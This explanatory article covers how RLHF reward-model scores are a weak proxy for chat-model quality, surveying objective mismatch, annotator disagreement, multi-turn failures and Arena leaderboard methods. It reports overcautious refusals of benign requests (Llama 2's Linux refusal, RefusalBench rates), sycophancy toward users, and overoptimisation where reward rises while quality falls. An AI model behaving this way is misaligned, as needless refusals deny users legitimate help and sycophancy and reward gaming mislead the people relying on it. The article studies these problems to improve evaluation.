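# Judging Chat Models: Why Quality Is Hard to Measure and Reward Model Scores Are a Weak Proxy for It

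## How chat models are trained and what "reward model score" means

A chat model is a language model that answers people in conversation, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Its developers start with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training is all the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

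Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that deals with qualities nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear. People compare replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which reply people will prefer. It gives each reply a number, called the reward. The developers then train the chat model to produce replies with high rewards. During this training, the chat model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the replies it might give to a prompt.

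Downstream quality, meaning how good the trained chat model is for the people who use it, needs evidence other than reward. Reward is easy to mistake for a measure of quality because it takes little compute to calculate and usually goes up during training.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for RLHF in 2022. By Lambert's account, its developers used roughly 10,000 examples to teach the question-and-answer format, 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, and much of the newer effort goes into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a maths answer or runs the code, so developers need no model of human preference. Developers still use reward models where no such check exists. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model best known for its verifiable rewards, combined them with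 rewards from preference models in its last training stage.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks "How do I kill a Linux process?", meaning how to stop a running program. Developers sample two replies from the chat model. Reply A explains the kill command, and reply B refuses, saying that killing is wrong.

A person reads both replies and picks A. From this pair, the reward model learns only which reply was chosen and which was rejected, not why. Some collection interfaces also record how strongly the person preferred one reply, such as the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work on Claude. But Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that almost everyone reduces these grades to chosen and rejected before training.

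The reward model usually begins as a copy of the instruction-tuned language model, altered so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a reply y. To get from choices to numbers, developers assume a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

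which depends only on the difference r_A − r_B. Fitting the reward model means making the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the quantity to minimise, averaged over all the pairs in the data, as

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's choice. Some invented scores for the two Linux replies show how it behaves:

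| Score of A (chosen) | Score of B (rejected) | Probability of the person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Each training step raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected reply's, by an amount proportional to one minus the probability in the third column. That factor is 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order and 0.27 for the pair in the right order, so the wrongly ordered pair changes the weights more.

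Adding ten to both scores would not change the last two columns. A reward of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward that the same reward model gives another reply to the same prompt. The loss does not put different reward models on a common scale.

With the reward model fixed, the developers turn to the policy. They look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

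where the average runs over prompts x from a training set and replies y that the policy itself generates, and π_ref is the policy as it stood before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It comes in units of nats and equals zero when nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Lambert explains the penalty as a guard for a starting model that already has many abilities, and against pursuing the reward too far.

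A toy case shows the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Suppose the only possible replies are A, the helpful one, and B, the refusal. The starting policy gives each half the time, and their scores are still 1.5 and 0.5. The best policy under the formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, the policy gives the helpful reply 73% of the time, the average reward rises from 1.00 to 1.23, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.11 nats. With β = 0.1, the policy refuses about once in 22,000 attempts, the average reward reaches 1.50, and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats.

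If the two scores were swapped, so that the refusal got 1.5, the policy would end up refusing almost every time, and the developers' training log would show the same climb from 1.00 to 1.50.

Real replies are too numerous to enumerate, so developers use approximate methods to raise the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples replies from the policy, scores them, and changes the weights to make replies that score above a learned estimate of the expected reward more probable, while limiting the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the learned estimate with the average score of a group of replies to the same prompt. Best-of-N sampling draws N replies, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights. In the toy case, best-of-2 returns the helpful reply 75% of the time, because it fails only when both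 draws are refusals, and best-of-4 returns it about 94% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) directly adjusts the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

In the last stage, developers evaluate the trained policy. They give it prompts from outside its training and ask people to compare its replies with another model's, or run benchmarks with known answers, or have a second language model grade the replies. This is the first stage at which the Linux user's problem can affect the result, and it does so only if the evaluation includes a prompt like it. Many developers then collect new preferences on the new model's replies, fit the next reward model to them and repeat the process.

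### Two numbers with one name

"Reward model score" can mean the average reward that the current policy's replies receive. Developers watch this number during training and use it to claim that training is working or that today's version of the policy is better than last week's.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set out what that claim would need. They posit an "oracular" reward, a function that captures people's preferences exactly and that no one has access to. Call it R_true. The performance that matters is the average of R_true over the policy's replies, and the performance that developers can compute is the average of r over the same replies. If the two functions sit on the same scale, then

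true gain from training = measured gain − growth in the average of (r − R_true)

The last term is the average amount by which the reward model overrates the policy's replies. If that amount stays constant during training, the measured gain equals the true gain, even if the reward model has other faults. But it has no particular reason to stay constant, because training changes which replies the policy produces and favours those the reward model rates highly, rightly or wrongly. Chaudhari and colleagues note that developers can verify only the rise in the estimate, which may be uninformative where the reward model is inaccurate on those replies.

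The other meaning of "score" is the reward model's accuracy on a test set. Each prompt in the set comes with two or more replies, one of which is known to be correct or preferred, and accuracy is how often the reward model gives that reply the highest number. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) mostly uses one correct reply and three wrong ones, so guessing would yield 25%; many other tests use pairs, where guessing yields 50%. Developers cite accuracy to claim that one reward model is better than another, and they usually also imply that a policy trained on the more accurate model will be better.

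A reward model's accuracy is measured on a fixed set of replies, which in RewardBench 2 came from 20 different models and from human writers. Average reward is measured on whatever replies the current policy writes, so training the policy against a frozen reward model can double the average reward without changing the reward model's accuracy.

The two numbers also depend on the reward model's output in different ways. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores for the replies to a prompt, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5. If every score is multiplied by ten, accuracy stays the same, but the average reward of every policy grows tenfold and the KL penalty, at the same β, has a tenth of its former weight relative to the reward. Training with two reward models of identical accuracy can therefore produce quite different policies. Lambert calls this kind of accuracy "a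 proxy for a proxy". It is a proxy for how useful the reward is as a training signal, and the reward is a proxy for what people want from the model.

### The case for an objective mismatch

The warning against treating these numbers as interchangeable goes back to a position paper. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, observed that developers of chat models build the reward model, the policy and the evaluation separately, and then assume that a good number in one place implies a good number in the next. They called the problem objective mismatch. (Chaudhari and colleagues use the same phrase for an earlier gap, between predicting text in pretraining and doing what a user wants.)

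Lambert and Calandra name three causes. First, reinforcement learning engineers usually take rising reward to mean that the model is improving. Second, the available evaluations cover only some of what people use chat models for. Third, developers assume that the reward model they trained is a suitable function to optimise.

Trusting the reward makes sense in the settings where the custom arose. In a video game, the points are the goal, so an agent that collects more of them is by definition a better player. A reward model, however, is only an estimate of people's choices, fitted to data. The assumption about suitability looks weakest, because the loss described earlier trains the reward model only to rank pairs of existing replies. It doesn't test what happens when a policy searches for the reply with the highest score.

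From these causes they draw three links along which the pipeline can come apart.

**Reward model and policy.** Developers want the policy to learn the preferences the reward model has captured, but not its errors. Lambert and Calandra point out that a good reward model's scores should track later evaluations, and that a policy need not easily reach a high reward on it. Yet developers commonly use extra computation, especially with larger models, to look for "stable" runs in which the reward keeps rising. Lambert and Calandra argue that this makes a mismatch more likely. They consider the link between reward model and policy to be the one that depends most on engineering, and so the one where progress is most likely. Overoptimisation, in which reward rises while quality falls, also occurs at this link.

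**Reward model and evaluation.** Developers train the reward model to agree with a pooled set of human choices and test it on choices held back from the same pool. Lambert and Calandra put the best accuracy on such tests at 60 to 75% in practice, and think reward models are unlikely ever to reach 100%. They consider matching the reward to the policy's intended use central to the problem, and think developers can influence that match mainly through how they collect preference data. A reward model could agree perfectly with paid annotators and still be a poor fit for the eventual users.

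According to the paper, the link between **policy and evaluation** contributes least to the mismatch, but it is where a developer can most easily see one. The developer can plot an evaluation result against reward during training and look for the point where the two diverge. The paper includes a sketch of such a plot to illustrate what one would expect to find.

They therefore advise anyone studying one part of the pipeline to hold the rest fixed, for instance by comparing reward models under the same evaluation, because otherwise nobody can tell which part caused a change. They add that DPO, which merges the reward model into the policy, still leaves open which preference data and evaluation to use.

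Lambert and Calandra cited models in public use as evidence that something was going wrong. The chat version of Llama 2, Meta's flagship open model of 2023, refused to answer the Linux prompt. OpenAI had acknowledged "cases of laziness" in a version of ChatGPT, and users were familiar with its hedging and wordiness. These examples fit the argument, but they also fit other explanations. The Linux refusal could come from a reward model that scores cautious language too highly, which is the paper's preferred explanation. It could equally come from annotators who followed instructions to reward caution, in which case the reward model worked as intended. Distinguishing between the two would require the reward model's scores for the replies in question, which the paper does not include.

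(A reader who goes to the paper should also know that its formula for the loss has the two scores in the wrong order. Minimising it as printed would train a reward model to score rejected replies higher.)

The term "objective mismatch" is older than its use for chat models. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) coined it for agents that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to an action and then plan with those predictions. The agent's designers train the predictor, or dynamics model, to be accurate about the next moment, but they use it to perform a task. They had assumed that better prediction meant better performance. The researchers could test this assumption because a simulator measures how well the agent performs the task.

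They trained 1,000 dynamics models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot, and plotted predictive accuracy against task reward. The two rose together on data from expert runs, but the relation broke down on data that covered more of the possible situations. They then took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176, where expert runs earned above 179, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without hurting the predictions. Over five trials, the reward fell to 98 while predictive accuracy rose slightly. This shows that a model can predict just as accurately and still earn a much lower reward, but because they searched for a bad model, it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one. Three years later, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*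 (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a range of proposed remedies.

The link to RLHF is an analogy in which the reward model replaces the dynamics model, accuracy on people's choices replaces accuracy about the next moment, and the trained chat model's quality replaces the balanced pole. Lambert and Calandra think the problem is worse for RLHF, partly because the preference data come from a closed set of comparisons that does not match the eventual users, and partly because "a good reply" is much vaguer than a pole that stays up. Researchers could plot accuracy against the true reward in the simulator, but no true reward is available for chat models. For their 2023 paper, they trained no policy, fitted no reward model and reported no correlation between reward and quality, whereas the 2020 work included 3,400 trained models. In defining the mismatch, they claim only that such a correlation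 "is not proven".

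## Why the quality of a conversation has become harder to define and score

Whether training has improved a chat model depends on what counts as a good reply. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, so everyone who marks it reaches the same score. An open request in a chat may have many good replies, each good in different respects, and the person scoring them often doesn't know what the user wanted the answer for. Scores on the older benchmarks were a poor guide to how models did in chat, as Lambert and Calandra noted, so researchers introduced tests of open conversation such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

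### One question, two rankings

Suppose a student writes, "I have a cold and an exam on Thursday. There are five antibiotic tablets left over from last winter. Should I take them all today or one a day?" The question assumes that antibiotics treat colds. They don't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria.

Reply A takes 30 words. It says neither, because antibiotics do nothing for a cold, and advises rest and fluids. Reply B takes 350 words. It sympathises about the exam, sets out a sensible plan for sleep, revision and symptom relief, explains how to ask for a postponement, and mentions near the end that antibiotics "may not help much". A rater might score the two replies from 1 to 5 as follows, and two services might weight the qualities differently:

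| Quality | Reply A | Reply B | Weight, medical information line | Weight, student support app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Candour | 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Suitable length | 5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Tone | 2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Total for A / B** | | | **4.25 / 3.45** | **3.05 / 4.35** |

The medical line prefers A and the support app prefers B, although they agree on every score in the table. With equal weights, A wins by 3.8 to 3.6. If correctness stays at a fifth of the weight, B wins once helpfulness and tone together get more than about 43%.

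Adding up weighted scores is also a choice. A doctor might instead fail any reply that leaves the student likely to take the tablets, however kind it is. A reward model gives each reply a single number, so these choices are built into the score through whatever weights its annotators happened to apply.

A better reply than either would open by correcting the mistake and then give B's plan. The qualities do not always conflict, but a rater can only choose between the replies they are given.

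### Users who disagree for good reasons

Real annotators apply different weights. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of human comparisons: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of replies and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different replies and at least one considered the difference more than slight. Annotators diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

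Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people reasonably differed over which they preferred. About a fifth of the disagreements came from prompts with more than one sensible reading, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", where one model replied by introducing itself as a database server and the other displayed a command prompt. Errors in the replies contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares are rough, since they rest on samples of at most 100 pairs and the coders agreed only moderately, but they suggest that careless annotators did not cause most of the disagreement.

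Sometimes two people judge the same reply differently because they disagree about its purpose. *GrowLoop*, a 2026 paper on evaluating conversation, describes a user who is about to be late on their third day at work because the subway is under maintenance. One annotator praised the reply's advice as logical and thorough, while another thought the user only needed to hear that the disruption was an acceptable excuse.

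Asking people to pick one winner also doesn't record how often they would accept several replies. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had 20 Malaysian participants mark replies as acceptable or not, with three replies and three participants for each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, or 79%, a majority accepted at least two of the replies. For example, two answers about Malaysia's year of independence can both be right, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. Chua and colleagues take the 79% as evidence of coexisting cultural and historical viewpoints. However, participants accepted 65% of all replies, and random acceptances at that rate would produce a majority for at least two replies on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore shows that several replies were often good enough, but it can't show that viewpoints were the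 reason.

Some recorded preferences don't reflect a settled view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that people shown the same pair of replies in a second session preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where the original preference was strong and 58.6% where it was slight. This instability also limits how well any reward model can predict people's choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes that developers keep annotations that reflect genuine differences in taste, but exclude or downweight those from people who had no preference and chose because the task required it. Developers can't tell from a single vote whether the person had a preference.

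The user's own needs can matter even when both replies look excellent to an outsider. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, generated 2,830 pairs of replies in which one reply met criteria specific to the user and the other deliberately avoided them. Human annotators scored the replies from 1 to 5. On factuality, the replies that met the user's criteria averaged 4.94 to 4.99 across three subject areas, and the others 4.55 to 4.72. On the user's own criteria, the averages were 4.84 to 4.93 and 1.44 to 1.49. The researchers built the large gap in on purpose, so it doesn't tell us how often real users are let down like this. It does show that a reply can pass every general check and still miss what the person asking cared about. (The rejected replies also scored about half a point lower on general helpfulness, so personal fit was not quite the only difference.)

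In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue mathematically that averaging over users who differ does limited harm. They study the ratio between the best average benefit users could get and the average benefit they get from a policy trained with RLHF. An earlier analysis had found that this ratio could grow exponentially with the parameter that sets how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. Oko and colleagues trace the exponential growth to preference data whose replies differ from those the starting policy produces. When the two match, the ratio grows at most linearly. This bound applies to the average benefit across users, so a policy could meet it and still serve some groups badly.

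### When a refusal is the right reply

A refusal can be the best reply to one user and useless to another who types the same words. The best-known mistaken refusal is Llama 2's response to a question about Linux processes. In the exchange Lambert reproduces, the model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being", then recommended several tools for managing processes, including the kill command. Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic, refused a similar request about Python processes. Lambert warns against blaming training alone, because the instructions and safety filters a company adds at deployment can also cause refusals. He also says such refusals have become less common.

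Current refusal rates vary widely with the prompts used. A LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, reports that in Anthropic's own test, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested many companies' models on biology research prompts. On prompts written to be legitimate research requests, models refused in 845 of 4,226 trials (20.0%) and complied only in part in another 18.0%. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, although it should refuse borderline prompts more often if its refusals are meant to track risk.

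Across all the biology prompts, including those with dangerous uses, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for the most permissive models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. A single refusal rate can't rank models, because neither extreme is obviously good. A model that refuses nothing scores perfectly on avoiding needless refusals but terribly on withholding dangerous help.

The two kinds of mistake can also change independently between versions. In the September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and that its replies were longer than desirable in some conversations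 about reducing harm.

### Faults that appear over many turns

Most of the examples so far concern a single reply, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects models' performance. They took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks in six areas, including code, database queries and school maths, and split each into pieces. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long before he is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one message at a time.

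Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance fell by 39% when the information arrived in pieces across several messages. Models that received all the reworded pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

Laban and colleagues also measured a model's ability separately from its consistency. For each task, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the model's ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a good and a bad run of the same task. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick to it. An evaluator who samples one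 conversation per task could easily see only a good run.

Newer models still lose accuracy in this way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of these tasks in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Mean accuracy was 91.73% when the task came in one message and 55.43% when it came in several. They also tested conversations in which the user proposes a change and then drops it, such as switching from four bags to two in a shopping calculation and then back to four. Accuracy fell by a further 8.06 percentage points, even though the correct answer stayed the same.

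How much scores drop when a task is split over several messages depends heavily on the task. On code, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96% in one message and 93% over several. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99% both ways, though two harmless clarifying questions lowered its score to 68%. On database queries, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 94% to 42%. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the split database tasks, which is suspiciously close for such different models and may mean that something in the tasks limits all their scores.

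Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users in the original experiment never correct a wrong assumption, though a real person might. Adding a second component between user and model, which rewrote the user's messages to match what the user meant, recovered much of the lost performance. On this view, the models have the ability but misread the user. The user gets the same bad answer under either explanation, but the two explanations call for different fixes.

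Scores fall similarly on real follow-up questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of questions from patients, with an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade replies) scoring answers from 0 to 100. From the first question to the second, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2, so the gap between them shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. The study did not also ask the later questions on their own, so they may simply be harder. Even so, a model's lead on first questions does not reliably carry over to later ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared models on the same tasks in a single turn and over several turns. Llama 3.3 70B's 5.1-point lead over a Gemma model disappeared when the information came over several turns.

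**Agreeing too readily.** Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also tends to appear late in a conversation. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user press eight current models over five messages each, across 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. An LLM judge looked for the strongest sentence the user could act on that favoured their side without good grounds. It rated the failure mild if the reply's recommendation would stay the same without that sentence, and severe if the takeaway would change.

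Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about a third of the failures were severe. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test of only the first reply would have missed nearly all of them. The rates are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed.

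They also used 110 further scenarios, similar to the antibiotics example, to score whether a model acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. Instructing the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4% but raised its acknowledgement failures from 5.5% to 41.8%. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its acknowledgement failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A benchmark that scored only sycophancy would have recorded a large improvement in both models. A third instruction, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested and left acknowledgement no worse. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that instruction against their own scoring rules, so the result shows that the trade-off is avoidable on this test, but perhaps not elsewhere.

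User ratings are an unreliable remedy for sycophancy because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, including in cases involving manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. The researchers worry that such replies erode users' judgement. A user's satisfaction at the end of a chat can therefore conflict with the user's interests, and anyone defining downstream quality has to decide how much each counts.

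### Errors that raters miss, and models too close to rank

Raters can also prefer a worse reply because they don't notice what is wrong with it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), over three rounds, evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and missed some factual errors. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the replies they compared and found that they often skipped the later part, especially in the reply they rejected. The study did not find that skipping led to more disagreement, but annotators who all stop early could agree and still be wrong. In the antibiotics example, the one sentence in reply B that matters for the student's health is near the end.

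Quality is harder to score in strong models because their remaining mistakes are harder to spot and the differences between them are small. If two models are equally good, the share of votes that each wins in n independent comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Even with unbiased human or LLM judges, it takes about 10,000 comparisons to separate a true 51% win rate from an even split by two standard errors. Pulipaka and colleagues found that repeating their conversations changed sycophancy rates by 3 to 5 points, so the 1.2-point difference between Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra can't establish which is less sycophantic.

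Newer models sometimes get worse at a subjective quality, but it takes matched data to tell a real decline from noise. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.629 points worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back unwanted advice, based on four shared scenarios. The paper corrected this after the researchers ran both models on the same 30 scenarios and Opus 4.7 did better. The 2.44-point drop they found for GPT-5 was large enough to hold up under the same check, and GPT-5.4 later recovered 1.71 points.

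### What objective checks can settle

Evaluators can still check much of a conversation's quality without asking for anyone's opinion, so quality is not entirely a matter of taste. They can run code, compare a calculation with the known answer, look up a factual claim or count the words in a reply that had to stay under 100. Most of the evidence for the decline over several turns comes from such checks. Laban and colleagues ran the code and database queries that models wrote, and Chen and colleagues used automatic verifiers throughout.

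Such checks matter more as chat models take on work that involves tools and many steps. The contents list of one Anthropic system card includes OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether a model can operate a computer and use websites, as well as tests of spreadsheet work, financial research and running a simulated vending business. It also includes tests of false premises, ambiguous requests and long conversations. For many of the practical tasks, an evaluator can inspect the result, for example by checking whether a file exists.

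Even there, the check may not measure what matters to the user. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested models that use tools over a first request and two follow-ups. Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within 1.2 points of each other on the first request, and then their scores fell by different amounts. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, also declined, but in 56.1% of its dialogues it had given its answer as ordinary text instead of calling the function that marks a task as finished, so the test left those tasks open. That is a failure for a developer whose software waits for the function call, but a person reading the answer might not have noticed anything wrong. The LLM judge also wasn't given the tool results from earlier requests, so some of the measured decline may come from the scoring.

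Checks on the final answer don't measure what the user went through to get it. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, a conversation ended as soon as the model produced a correct answer, and earlier wrong attempts did not lower its score, even though a real user might have acted on the first one.

Checks also don't establish how much each quality should count. An evaluator can verify that neither reply to the student recommends a dose, that A says plainly that antibiotics don't work on colds, and that B only hints at it. But the evaluator can't use such checks to decide how much B's plan for the exam should count relative to A's greater candour.

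## What human votes and LLM judges measure

When there is no answer key, an evaluator can ask a person or an LLM for an overall verdict and let them decide how much each quality counts. Developers get most of these verdicts from members of the public, who choose between two replies, and from LLM judges, which are much cheaper. Each verdict covers a single reply or a pair, but developers mostly combine many verdicts to rank models.

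### How public votes become a ranking

The best-known public vote began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month when it announced the latest name.

A user types any prompt, receives replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Users can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they know what they wanted, which a paid annotator often has to guess.

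Arena's visitors write the prompts, and they are not a random sample of people who use chat models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the platform, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) say its users lean towards developers. They point to a released set of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer.

Simple win rates would make a poor ranking, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead fits the same Bradley-Terry model that developers use for reward models, but with one score s for each model instead of one for each reply:

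P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

The 400 is a convention from chess ratings and only sets the scale of the ratings. A gap of 20 points gives an expected win rate of 52.9%, so the higher-ranked model would still lose about 47 of every 100 decisive votes. A gap of 100 points gives 64%. The fit also predicts win rates for pairs that were never compared directly. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, each gap is about 70 points, and X should beat Z about 69% of the time.

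Every score comes with a confidence interval. Arena used to compute these intervals by bootstrapping: redrawing the votes at random many times, refitting the scores each time and measuring how much they move. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says it switched in July 2025 to a formula that gives almost the same intervals with far less computation. Based on the standard error given earlier for a win rate, distinguishing a 20-point lead from no lead takes about 1,200 direct votes between two models. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed, and those votes are spread over many opponents.

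Many neighbouring ranks are therefore ties in practice. Next to each rank, Arena now shows a "rank spread", the range from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

These intervals account for random variation in votes, but not for problems with how models are paired or when they are compared. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking methods in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Glicko, a ranking system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when they were uneven. Arena gives more weight to rare kinds of battles, which helps correct for this unevenness.

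Reweighting can't make up for missing votes, though. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, and that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model keeps the score it earned on the older mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks shifted, changed the order of the other three.

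Voters also have biases. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. It found that voters in these battles favoured the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression. It also discards some votes before fitting, including votes on heavily repeated prompts (about 10% of all votes), votes where the user tried to make a model reveal its name (under 4%), and votes from users who seem to vote arbitrarily.

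### Separating style from substance

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, did better on Chatbot Arena in 2024 than LMSYS, the group running the leaderboard, had expected, and Anthropic's Claude models did worse. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether the length and formatting of responses explained this.

The method adds style to the regression as if it were another competitor:

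log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ · z

Here β is a model's strength, z lists the differences in style between the two replies, and γ holds one coefficient for each kind of difference. LMSYS compared length in tokens and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for both replies, which for length gives (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), and then normalised. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520. The regression estimates β and γ together from the votes, and β then describes how a model would fare if both replies had the same length and formatting.

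Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, then a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 Arena points, enough to win 56% of votes between equally strong models. Several ranks moved a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
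|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The top two models kept their ranks. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

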